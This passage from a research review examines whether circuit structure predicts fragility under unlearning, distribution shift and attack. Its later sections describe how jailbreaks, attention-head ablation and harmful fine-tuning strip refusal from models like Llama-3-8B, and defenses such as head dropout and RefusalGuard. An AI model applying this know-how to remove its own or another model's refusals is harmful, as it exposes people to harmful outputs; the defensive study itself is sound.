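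The results carry over from one unlearning method to another. The researchers built the reference circuits with a simple method called GradDiff, but with the three other methods, the hard set was also 10.4 to 18.3 points below the standard set. When they rebuilt the references with one of those methods, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones.

The second problem is that CUD disagrees with another measure of the same thing. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD). The idea comes from the observation that minor brain injuries tend to disrupt recent memories more than old ones. They add a small amount of random noise to all of a model's weights and measure the relative change in the log-probability of each token in a sample:

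relative change = (log-probability before − log-probability after) / log-probability before

If noise lowers a token's log-probability from −2.0 to −2.2, the size of the relative change is 0.1. MRD adds up these changes over the sample's tokens and averages over many random draws of the noise. Despite the name, a low value means the sample is harder to remove, because noise barely affects it.

Feng and colleagues tested MRD by making models forget individual samples and counting the training updates this took. Samples with lower MRD needed more updates, and the order was mostly the same across unlearning methods. But the test covered only ten samples in each of two tasks. Samples that appeared often in the training data, or that the model already gave a high probability, tended to have low MRD. Familiar material, which is hard to forget by accident, therefore also seems hard to remove deliberately.

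Cheng and colleagues compared the two measures after converting MRD so that a high value means a difficult sample, as it does for CUD. Two good measures of difficulty should correlate positively. The correlation was −0.27, so the samples that CUD rates as hard tend to be slightly easier according to MRD. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two capture different information. That may be true, but both are meant to predict how hard a sample is to unlearn, and they can't both be right about the samples on which they disagree.

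Curvature may be one reason for the difference. MRD uses random noise, so it reflects a sample's average sensitivity, whereas unlearning pushes the weights in a direction chosen to erase the sample. Two samples with the same MRD could respond very differently to unlearning. The studies also define difficulty differently. Feng and colleagues counted the updates needed to forget one sample, mostly in models with 7 billion parameters, while Cheng and colleagues measured how much text a 1-billion-parameter model could still reproduce after unlearning a whole set. To learn which predictor is better, researchers would need to compute both for the same samples and unlearn each sample separately.

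### Does concentrated mean fragile?

Research on refusal and unlearning seems to show that behaviors are more fragile when they depend on a small part of the model. Refusal depends on a small region of weights, its sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and it breaks easily. Facts that rely on a few edges are easier to erase than facts that rely on many.

However, these studies measure three different kinds of concentration. Wei and colleagues count the weights that matter for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. Guo and colleagues measure how much of a behavior's sensitivity lies in one direction. For Cheng and colleagues, concentration means that many easy-to-erase samples use the same edges. This describes the samples as a group, and each one could still have a large circuit with its effect spread evenly across the edges. Sharing edges could also make samples easy to erase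 for another reason, since an update that removes one sample would damage the others too.

The findings on depth also differ. Cheng and colleagues find that the facts hardest to erase rely more on late layers and on edges that lead to the output. Guo and colleagues trace the fragility of refusal to late layers too, and the Geometric Fragility Score gives those layers the most weight. Depth may therefore have opposite effects on different behaviors, or under different kinds of training. Unlearning is meant to remove a fact wherever it is stored, while harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal just by changing the final choice between refusing and complying.

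The Geometric Fragility Score also fits poorly with the idea that concentration makes a model fragile. The score is low, meaning the model should be robust, when the most prominent direction created by training coincides with the refusal direction. But a model that relied on one direction for both would seem more concentrated, and so more fragile by the usual argument.

The most direct test would be to measure how much of each behavior's causal effect rests on a few components, then fine-tune the model and compare the damage across behaviors. Yao and colleagues came closest to doing this. In GPT-2 Large, they found a correlation of 0.25 between forgetting and the standard deviation of a circuit's edge attribution scores, which is higher when a few edges dominate. This weakly supports the idea that behaviors relying on a few components are more fragile, but the standard deviation also rises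 when all the scores are larger, and the highest single edge score had a correlation of only 0.13 with forgetting.

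## Forecasts checked against unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Even if its weights stay the same, a model can fail when its inputs differ from its training data. An image classifier trained on photographs may misclassify drawings, and a language model may solve a math problem but fail when the characters have different names. Most attempts to forecast such failures from circuits concern image classifiers, for which researchers have standard sets of unfamiliar images and can train dozens of comparable models.

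### Choosing a vision model before deployment

Suppose a hospital wants to choose among a hundred trained classifiers, but its own images are unlabeled, so it can't measure accuracy on them. Peng and colleagues propose a score for choosing without labels, called Dependency Depth Bias (DDB). They study vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

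They first estimate how much each edge matters on the unlabeled images:

c(e) = average KL divergence between the model's output without edge e and its normal output

This needs no labels because it compares the model only with itself. The researchers use EAP-IG to estimate the effect of replacing each edge's activity with its average. They keep a weight for every edge instead of cutting the circuit off at some size, so they don't have to choose a faithfulness threshold.

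Peng and colleagues then added up the edge weights between each pair of layers and looked for patterns that went with high accuracy on unfamiliar images. Models that did well relied more on deep layers, and models that did badly relied more on shallow ones. The proposed explanation is that shallow layers pick up surface features peculiar to one kind of image, while deep layers represent what the image shows. The score is

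DDB = log(total weight of deep edges / total weight of shallow edges)

The most successful version counts only edges that lead directly to the output. If the deep edges have a total weight of 8 and the shallow ones 1, DDB is log 8, or about 2.1. If the totals are equal, DDB is 0. During training, DDB rose from 2.6 to 4.1 in models that generalized well and stayed near −0.9 in models that generalized poorly.

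The researchers tested the score on three datasets, using pools of 72 to 144 vision transformers. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several hospitals, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. The models in each pool learned from one domain, such as cartoons, and the researchers measured their accuracy on another, such as sketches. Peng and colleagues plot 26 such combinations.

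Peng and colleagues report that DDB beat existing methods by an average of 13.4%. This is an absolute difference, from 0.632 to 0.766 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each figure is the average of R² (the share of the variation in accuracy that a method's score accounts for) and two rank correlations. The best competing predictor was each model's accuracy on familiar images.

Choosing a model only requires ranking the candidates, and DDB often ranks them only slightly better than other methods do. On PACS, the rank correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar images was 0.90 for DDB and 0.88 for accuracy on familiar images. On Camelyon17, it was 0.82 for DDB and 0.80 for a method based on the model's confidence. The improvement was clear on Terra Incognita, where DDB reached 0.84 and the best other method reached about 0.73.

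The mix of models also makes high correlations easier to get. One-sixth of each pool started from random weights, and another sixth from a kind of pretraining that worked poorly on PACS. On unfamiliar PACS images, these two groups averaged 20% and 24% accuracy, while the other four averaged between 66% and 70%. A score that only separated the weak models from the strong ones, and ordered models at random within those two sets, would still have a rank correlation of about 0.67. Few developers would consider the weak models, so a more useful test would rank only the strong ones.

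Another problem is that DDB forecasts a model's accuracy rather than how much accuracy it will lose. On PACS, models pretrained on ImageNet-21k fell from 97% on familiar images to 68% on unfamiliar ones. Models that started from random weights fell from 48% to 20%. The losses were almost equal, but a good forecast of accuracy would rank the two groups far apart.

The researchers also found the pattern behind DDB in the same 26 combinations they used to test it. Banerjee and colleagues tested DDB more fairly by computing it on two datasets that had not been used to design it. Its rank correlation was 0.79 on Office-Home and 0.63 on DomainNet, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for accuracy on familiar images, so its advantage almost disappeared on DomainNet, the larger and harder dataset. The comparison is rough because they computed DDB only for vision transformers and the accuracy baseline for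 a wider set of models.

### Monitoring a model after deployment

Once a developer has released a model, the question becomes whether it still works on the images it now receives. DDB is little help here, because the balance between deep and shallow layers changes little within one model. Peng and colleagues instead compare the circuit the model uses on new images with the one it uses on familiar images. They call the difference the Circuit Shift Score:

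CSS = d(R(c_familiar), R(c_new))

R is a way of representing the edge weights, and d is a distance measure. The best version ranks all the edges by weight on each set of images, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. With four edges, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.8, and reversing the order gives −1. The lower the correlation, the more accuracy the model should have lost.

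Versions that treated the circuit as a graph, for example by comparing which edges appeared in both circuits, did worse. The successful forecast used changes in the importance of individual edges and did not use a circuit's size, density or hubs.

In this experiment, the researchers used one model per dataset and correlated each model's score with its accuracy across unfamiliar domains. They added the datasets FMoW, which has satellite images from different years and regions, and ImageNet, with photographs altered by blur, snow or frost.

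| Dataset | Unfamiliar domains | Rank correlation, CSS | Rank correlation, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| FMoW | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Camelyon17 | 34 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 27 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The reported 34.1% gain is again an absolute difference, from 0.470 to 0.811 on the combined scale. Most of it comes from PACS and Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 result is more impressive because the circuits helped predict accuracy on those tissue samples, while confidence was almost useless.

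The PACS result is weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues made its nine domains by randomly splitting each of three original domains (paintings, cartoons and photographs) into three parts. A score that ranked the three original domains correctly would have an expected rank correlation of 0.9 even if it ordered the parts within each domain at random, and it would rank the three correctly by chance one time in six. The whole experiment also involves only four models, so it is still uncertain how often the score would work for a new one.

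To use the score as an alarm, a developer must decide how low it can fall before the alarm goes off. The researchers make 39 altered versions of the familiar data, for example by adding fog or turning photographs into cartoons. They set the alarm at the score of the version whose accuracy is closest to the lowest acceptable level. This method assumes that real changes affect circuits in much the same way as artificial ones. Computing the score also takes longer than checking confidence, about 1,585 milliseconds for 32 images compared with 123 for an ordinary run of the model. Using plain EAP instead of EAP-IG would make the computation roughly five times faster.

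### The Circuit Alignment Score

Both of these scores require images from the new setting. Banerjee and colleagues try to forecast accuracy without such images. They reason that if a model uses the same circuit to recognize dogs in photographs and in paintings, it has probably learned something general about dogs and should also recognize them in sketches.

They extract a separate circuit for every class in every familiar domain. A graph kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two graphs, then compares the circuits and gives a value between 0 and 1. One kernel counts small tree-shaped patterns of nodes that the graphs have in common, another compares random walks through them, and a third measures how much work it would take to turn one graph into the other. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another, the Circuit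 Alignment Score is

CAS = (average of Sᵢⱼ where i = j) − (average of Sᵢⱼ where i ≠ j)

Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and those for horses 0.6. If the two comparisons between dogs and horses give 0.3 and 0.1, the score is the difference between the averages, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The score falls if a class's circuit changes between domains, or if the circuits for different classes become more similar.

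Extracting the circuits requires images from the familiar domains and an additional component trained on them, although the paper describes the forecast as made from weights alone. The method also requires at least two familiar domains, because with only one there is nothing to compare.

The researchers argue that measures based on activations can't forecast accuracy on unfamiliar images, because two models can have the same activations but compute them differently. This argument works only if the models agree on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. If they computed the same function on every possible image, their accuracy would always be the same, and there would be no need for a forecast to distinguish them.

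Their main theorem concerns how many domains are enough. Suppose that one model has a higher true average CAS than another by an amount m, and that the difference varies between domains with standard deviation σ. With M randomly chosen domains, the probability of ranking the two models the wrong way round is at most

σ² / (M × m²)

If m and σ are both 0.1 and there are three domains, the bound is 1/3. If σ is 0.2 instead, the bound is 4/3, which is too large to be informative. The theorem follows from a standard inequality about averages and would hold for almost any score computed this way. It guarantees that, with enough domains, the measured CAS ranking approaches the true CAS ranking.

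Banerjee and colleagues assume that whenever one model is more accurate than another, it also has the higher CAS. They prove only that a model with perfect accuracy in every domain must have aligned circuits, which doesn't guarantee that the CAS and accuracy rankings match. A less accurate model could use different circuits for photographed and sketched dogs and still recognize most of both. Their own data also contradict the assumption. The rank correlation is high, at 0.88, but that still means roughly one pair of models in seven is in the wrong order.

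The case for the score therefore rests on the experiments, which are fairly good. The researchers trained 48 models using combinations of four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. They held out each PACS domain in turn, computed CAS from the other three, and compared it with accuracy on the held-out domain.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
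| CAS, tree-pattern kernel | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| CAS, optimal-transport kernel | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| CAS, random-walk kernel | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on familiar images | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Best similarity measure based on activations | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

On all three datasets, CAS was a clearly better predictor than accuracy on familiar images when it used the best kernel, but barely better on any of them when it used the random-walk kernel. The circuits were the same, so the forecast depends heavily on how one measures graph similarity, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one kernel over another.

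CAS might only reflect which training method or architecture produced a model. Both CAS and accuracy were low in models trained in the ordinary way and high in those trained with a method designed to find stable features. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the rank correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.95 among models with the same architecture.

The practical benefit was modest. In a test with cartoons as the unfamiliar domain, a developer who tried the models in order of CAS would have found the best one within five attempts, compared with seven if they had gone in order of accuracy on familiar images.

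Differences between circuits can also come from the method used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extracts circuits for the same class from ImageNet and from shifted collections of images. One method leaves out components it can't reliably select. Its circuits overlapped more than those from standard methods, except on one collection where both varied widely. Some apparent changes in the model may therefore be noise from the search, which would affect both CAS and CSS.

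### Whether a language model reuses its circuits

No study of language models has a pool comparable to the 48 classifiers, and the evidence comes mostly from case studies. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) starts from an idea much like the one behind CAS. A model that has really learned to add should use the same circuit for all additions, however long the numbers are. If it uses a different circuit for each length, it will eventually fail at some length.

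Sun divides a task into subtasks and estimates the importance of every edge for each one. The model's circuit stability is the average rank correlation between these estimates across pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, circuit stability is the lowest of the resulting averages.

The main example is addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters and more than 79,000 edges. The 64 subtasks cover all combinations of numbers with one to eight digits. Sun linked subtasks whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%.

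The groups depend on the cutoff, since at 0.4 all 64 subtasks fall into one group. The subtasks also come from one model, and neighboring ones are very similar, so they are much weaker evidence than 64 separate behaviors would be.

The second example is true-or-false logic in a model called Phi-1.5. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" doesn't change its value, but the model used different circuits for the two versions and its performance fell by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", the model again used different circuits, but its performance held steady. Sun considers the change of circuits appropriate in the second case because parentheses can change the meaning of such an expression. That is reasonable, but it means that low stability predicts failure only if a researcher already knows that the circuits should be the same. It is much harder to say which inputs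 should share a circuit when a model is refusing harmful requests or giving medical advice.

In a third example, Sun asked two larger models whether statements about sports were plausible. Prompting them to reason step by step raised their accuracy and circuit stability. The three examples cover four models, and the study reports no correlation between stability and generalization from one model to another.

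Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report such a correlation in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*. They study compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model that has learned "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice". Their Compositional Modularity Index, which they estimate by activation patching, measures how consistently a model's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. Unlike graph modularity, it does not measure how cleanly a circuit divides into groups.

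If the index is at least M₀ on the training data, the extra loss of accuracy on new combinations is provably at most proportional to 1 − M₀, plus statistical terms. Perfect consistency (M₀ = 1) would therefore leave almost no extra loss. In experiments with four transformer architectures and two benchmarks, the index correlated strongly with accuracy on new combinations (r = 0.94, p < 10⁻⁶).

That p-value suggests more independent evidence than there is. A correlation of 0.94 needs at least 14 data points to produce a p-value that low, but testing four architectures on two benchmarks gives only eight. The rest must be repeated measurements of the same architectures. If each architecture counts once, the p-value is 0.06. One of the four was deliberately modular, so it may differ from the others in several ways that help with new combinations.

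### Detecting an error on one input

Researchers have also used circuits to detect mistakes as a model makes them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning steps that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes when solving a problem. They replaced each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP using a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. For each step, they drew an attribution graph that traces how these features influenced each other and the output.

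They summarized each graph with three kinds of numbers. The first describes the whole computation, such as how many features were active and how confident the output was. The second describes individual features, including how active they were and in which layers. The third describes the graph's shape, including density, degree and betweenness. They then trained a standard classifier on labeled examples to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

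The researchers ran tests on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The figures below are AUCs for telling wrong steps from correct ones, so guessing would give 0.5. The baseline is the best of ten methods that use the model's output or internal activity but not a graph.

| Tested on | Baseline | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
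|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Word problems | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but little of it carries over from one kind of task to another. A classifier trained on logic did worse than guessing on word problems. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this, so one classifier can learn several signs of error if it is trained on labeled examples of each.

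The shape of the graph also contributed least to the classifier's performance. On arithmetic, leaving out density, centrality and the other measures of shape lowered the AUC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out which individual features were active, and how strongly, lowered it to 0.883.

In one case, the model had to compute 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the error to a very active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched the feature off, the model added 7 and reached the right answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two selected examples show that certain features caused certain mistakes, but they don't show that a graph's shape causes mistakes.

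Detecting errors is different from forecasting fragility. The classifier examines a completed computation and judges that one answer. It could catch nine out of ten addition mistakes without showing whether fine-tuning or longer numbers would harm addition more than multiplication. A developer could add up its warnings over many new inputs to estimate how often the model fails on them, much as the Circuit Shift Score does. But the warnings would have to stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and the classifier's poor transfer between tasks gives reason to doubt that. The warnings are also too imprecise for routine use, since catching 95% of the errors in word problems would mean flagging 80% of the correct steps too.

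In a test that may look similar, Senthil Kumar ran a small circuit on its own and used its margin between the right answer and its rival to predict which questions the whole model would get wrong. Across 11 combinations of model and task, the median AUC was 0.89 for circuits that further training had concentrated into few edges, and 0.65 for ordinary circuits of the same size. The whole model's own margin would score a perfect 1, because it defines what counts as an error, so these scores measure how closely the small circuit matches the whole model.

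### Adversarial inputs

Early studies of network structure and adversarial attacks used small image classifiers. Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021), in *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks*, generated 100 random graphs and used each to wire a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained each network from six starting points, producing 600 trained networks. One of their attacks shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and another changes a single pixel.

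Most correlations between wiring and attack success were weak, and the paper reports the most interesting one inconsistently. Its table gives a rank correlation of 0.32 between density and errors under the first attack, which would mean denser networks are more fragile, but the discussion of the table gives −0.26. The researchers decline to draw strong conclusions. Their graphs also show only the connections a network was allowed to have, not the ones it used after training.

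Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, came closer to studying circuits because their graphs depend on the input. They weighted each connection by its strength multiplied by the activity of the neuron it comes from. They hypothesized that ordinary images pass mainly through a few strong routes, while attacked images spread into connections that training had hardly strengthened. They kept only these weak connections and compared their patterns for ordinary and attacked images.

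The patterns differed enough to detect attacked images. This worked better than two leading methods of the time in most cases and about as well in the remaining one. Like the work on reasoning steps, this method detects a problem in a particular input. It also suggests that networks with more undertrained connections should be easier to attack and that removing those connections should help, but the researchers left that forecast to future work. When Ben Amor and colleagues removed connections at random, their network became less robust.

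The closest recent work on language models concerns harmless rewording. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) gave three models 677 word problems from GSM8K, along with altered versions. They changed the characters' names in about half of the altered versions and rewrote the numbers in the rest, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They counted how often a model solved the original but failed the altered version.

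For 60 such failures in each model, they tried to find where the computation had gone wrong. They reran the altered problem, copying in activity from the original problem one layer at a time at the tokens that differed. If copying at some layer restored the right answer, the failure had a specific location. They also tried to repair the models by retraining a few layers or adding a correction to a layer's activity.

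| Model | Failures after renaming | Failures after rewriting numbers | Failures overall | Restored by patching | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. Mistral's and Qwen's failures differ in whether attention or the MLPs contribute more. Han and colleagues interpret the disturbance as passing through a narrow bottleneck in Llama and spreading along redundant routes in the other two models.

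Llama's failures were concentrated and the other two models' failures were spread out, but Llama's failure rate fell between theirs. This doesn't support a link between concentration and fragility, though three models are too few to rule one out. The type of failure did correspond to ease of repair, with Llama's failures the easiest, but that could also be luck because one of the three models had to rank first. Even in Llama, the best method left almost 88% of the failures in place.

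The researchers also tried to predict individual failures from how a small difference grows as it passes through the model. They compared each layer's implied predictions for the original and altered problems, found the first layer where the top prediction differs, and calculated the share of later layers where the gap widens. This measure had an AUC of 0.68 in Mistral, but 0.59 in Llama and 0.56 in Qwen were hardly better than guessing. It also requires running both versions of the problem, and a developer who has done that can simply compare the two answers.

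None of the changes in this study came from an attacker trying to make the model fail, and the researchers did not measure the size, density or concentration of any circuit. As with fine-tuning, a direct test would compare many behaviors of one model, here by attacking each with equal effort. Researchers would have to repeat the test on models with different training, because training on attacked inputs may change both a circuit's size and its resistance to attack.

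## Experiments that change a model's internal structure by training

Most forecasts so far rest on comparisons between behaviors or models that differ in more than their structure. In GPT-2 Large, for example, facts with denser circuits faded more during later training, but the model had also learned those facts more strongly. To separate such explanations, researchers train two versions of a model that perform a behavior equally well but differ in structure, damage both in the same way, and compare how much each version's performance drops.

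Some studies make a model more robust and then measure how its structure has changed. They don't show whether changing the structure would make a model more robust, because robustness training could shrink a circuit as a side effect while the robustness comes from something else. Similarly, regular exercise lowers both a person's resting heart rate and their risk of heart disease, but a drug that slows the heart need not lower the risk.

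Researchers who change the structure first still need a control, because the training will probably change other things too. The control can be the same training without the structural change or a second way of producing the same structure.

### Adversarial training and circuit size

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, took the reverse approach. Elimadi trained seven copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, and the other six had adversarial training, which includes inputs altered to make the model fail. The attack took ten steps to push the vectors that represent the tokens toward a higher loss, moving each by at most 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average vector length. The attacked text had a weight of 20% or 50% in the training loss.

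On new web text, the attack raised the ordinary version's loss by 1.64 and the most robust version's by 0.36. Two of the adversarial versions failed a further check because they did much better against a weak one-step attack than against the full one, which suggests they may only look robust. All seven versions still gave the right name in 99.4% to 99.6% of indirect object identification (IOI) sentences.

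Elimadi then used EAP-IG to find each version's IOI circuit and repeated the comparison with two models trained on a second web-text dataset, FineWeb. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges each circuit needed to reach a given faithfulness.

| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Most robust version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
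| Three other versions that passed the check | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary training, FineWeb | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Adversarial training, FineWeb | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The faithfulness threshold affects whether robust models appear to have larger, equal or smaller circuits than ordinary ones. At 70% faithfulness, the most robust version needed more edges than the ordinary one. At 85%, robustness made no difference to circuit size. At 90% and 95%, every robust model had a smaller circuit than its ordinary counterpart.

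The large gaps in circuit size at high thresholds come partly from how slowly faithfulness rises as edges are added. With 1,000 edges, the ordinary model's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.87 and the most robust model's has 0.91. The ordinary model's circuit needs another 3,000 edges to reach 0.90, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a fourfold difference in size. The robust model's faithfulness also fluctuates, reaching 0.97 at 2,000 edges, falling to 0.92 at 4,000 and recovering to 0.98 at 8,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 0.95 as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, which is half of the ordinary model's 16,000 rather than an eighth.

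The comparisons are not fully independent because all the robust versions in the main experiment share one ordinary model as their baseline. An unusually large circuit in that model would affect every comparison. The only other baseline, from the FineWeb experiment, needed half as many edges at 95%. Elimadi searched for each circuit only once and did not measure how much circuit size varies between ordinary training runs.

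Elimadi also tested greater-than, a task in which the model must complete a date range with an end year later than the start year. Adversarial training weakened this behavior. The probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones was 0.67 in the ordinary model and 0.44 in the most robust one. The robust model needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness, compared with 8,000 for the ordinary model, although both reached 90% with 256. Elimadi does not treat this as support for the main result, because a weaker behavior might need fewer edges. The same concern applies to IOI to some extent, because faithfulness depends on the margin between the two names, which can change while accuracy stays near 100%.

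The main limitation for the question of fragility is that Elimadi measured robustness on general web text and did not test whether attacks on IOI sentences succeed less often in the robust models. The experiment links a model's overall resistance to attack with the size of one circuit, but it doesn't show that the behavior is harder to break when its circuit is smaller.

### Superposition and vulnerability

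The robust model was also simpler in that it used fewer features. Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a layer's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. On the IOI sentences, 1,196 features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one.

This fits the hypothesis that superposition makes neural networks vulnerable to attack. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. The features then interfere with each other, and an attacker might exploit the interference. If this interference is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

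Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction on image classifiers. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a layer's features, then calculated pᵢ, each feature's share of the total activity. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so four equally active features in two neurons give a value of 2.

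Adversarial training raised F in some cases and lowered it in others. When a network had to distinguish two classes of images, F as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. The effect also depended on capacity, as networks with eight hidden neurons lost features while those with 512 gained them. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones.

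Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping features if it doesn't. A network can therefore become robust without reducing superposition. By this account, GPT-2 small lost features because predicting web text is a hard task for such a small model. A larger model might gain features under the same training, and its circuits might not shrink.

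Bereska and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. To test whether superposition causes vulnerability, they propose limiting superposition through the network's architecture and measuring robustness.

### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how concentrated refusal was in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters before changing the models' structure. For each of 50 harmful requests, they ranked the attention heads by how strongly each head's output pointed along the refusal direction, then ablated the highest-ranked ones. Ablating a moderate number of heads made the models much more harmful. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a request it had previously refused with 50 of its 1,024 heads ablated.

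They also found that under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the outputs of the eight most important heads pointed less strongly along the refusal direction. The researchers infer that jailbreaks exploit the concentration of refusal in a few heads. But any attack that stops a model from refusing would probably have this effect, however many heads were involved in refusal.

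Their remedy is attention-head dropout. They collected each model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions, then trained the model to reproduce them while randomly switching off half of its heads. Since any head might be missing, the model can't rely on just a few. They also trained it on harmless instructions with every head switched on, to preserve its general ability.

After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers ablated heads. This partly reflects the training itself, in which the model learned to refuse with half its heads missing. The jailbreaks were a more independent test. Two are versions of AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. SI-GCG adds an optimized string of text to the request, and the adaptive attack uses random search guided by the model's output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers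 before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models did not achieve this by refusing everything. On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, refusal rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, and scores on general tests changed by at most about three points.

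These improvements are large, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in structure caused them. Huang and colleagues compare each trained model with the original, which had neither the dropout nor the extra training on 256 harmful instructions, and that extra training might account for much of the gain. They include no control model trained on the same examples with all its heads switched on. If such a model resisted jailbreaks equally well while its refusals still depended on a few heads, spreading refusal across more heads would not be the cause.

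Spreading a behavior out may also use up capacity. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout of individual neurons in small networks reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that each feature then occupies several neurons, leaving room for fewer features.

### Preserving the refusal directions

Another approach keeps the existing structure in place while the model learns something new. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) first studied ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. They identified a small set of directions in the residual stream that together carry refusal. As fine-tuning progressed, harmful requests produced less and less activity along these directions, the directions shifted, and the model gave harmful answers more often.

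RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small edits to its internal activity instead. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (length of the edit along the refusal directions)²

If an edit moves the activity 3 units along the refusal directions and 4 units at right angles to them, the penalty is 9λ. The 4 units add nothing to the penalty, so the model can still learn, but mostly in directions that don't affect refusal.

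The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on ten harmful examples, then tested them on three sets of harmful requests. With LoRA, attacks succeeded 68% to 75% of the time. Two earlier methods that also act on internal activity lowered this to between 10.5% and 30%, and RefusalGuard lowered it to between 0.9% and 3%. However, Llama's accuracy on math problems was lower with RefusalGuard (67%) than with LoRA (76%).

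The comparison with LoRA changes both the kind of fine-tuning and the penalty. Asif and Amiri also trained Llama with the same kind of edits but no penalty, and it too rapidly became more harmful, so the penalty does seem to matter. It is less clear that it matters which directions are penalized, because a penalty on any set of directions might reduce how much the model learns from ten examples. Researchers could test this by penalizing the same number of other directions and checking whether refusal still collapses.

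The number of training examples may also matter. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for safety helped after training on ten harmless examples but hardly at all after 100. A longer attack might also overcome RefusalGuard.

Even with these controls, the experiment would not show that one structure is less fragile than another, because the method protects the refusal structure each model already has. Asif and Amiri suggest that refusal is more brittle when harmful requests activate only a few of the refusal directions. Testing this would require training models to differ in how many refusal directions harmful requests activate.

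### Shrinking a circuit on purpose

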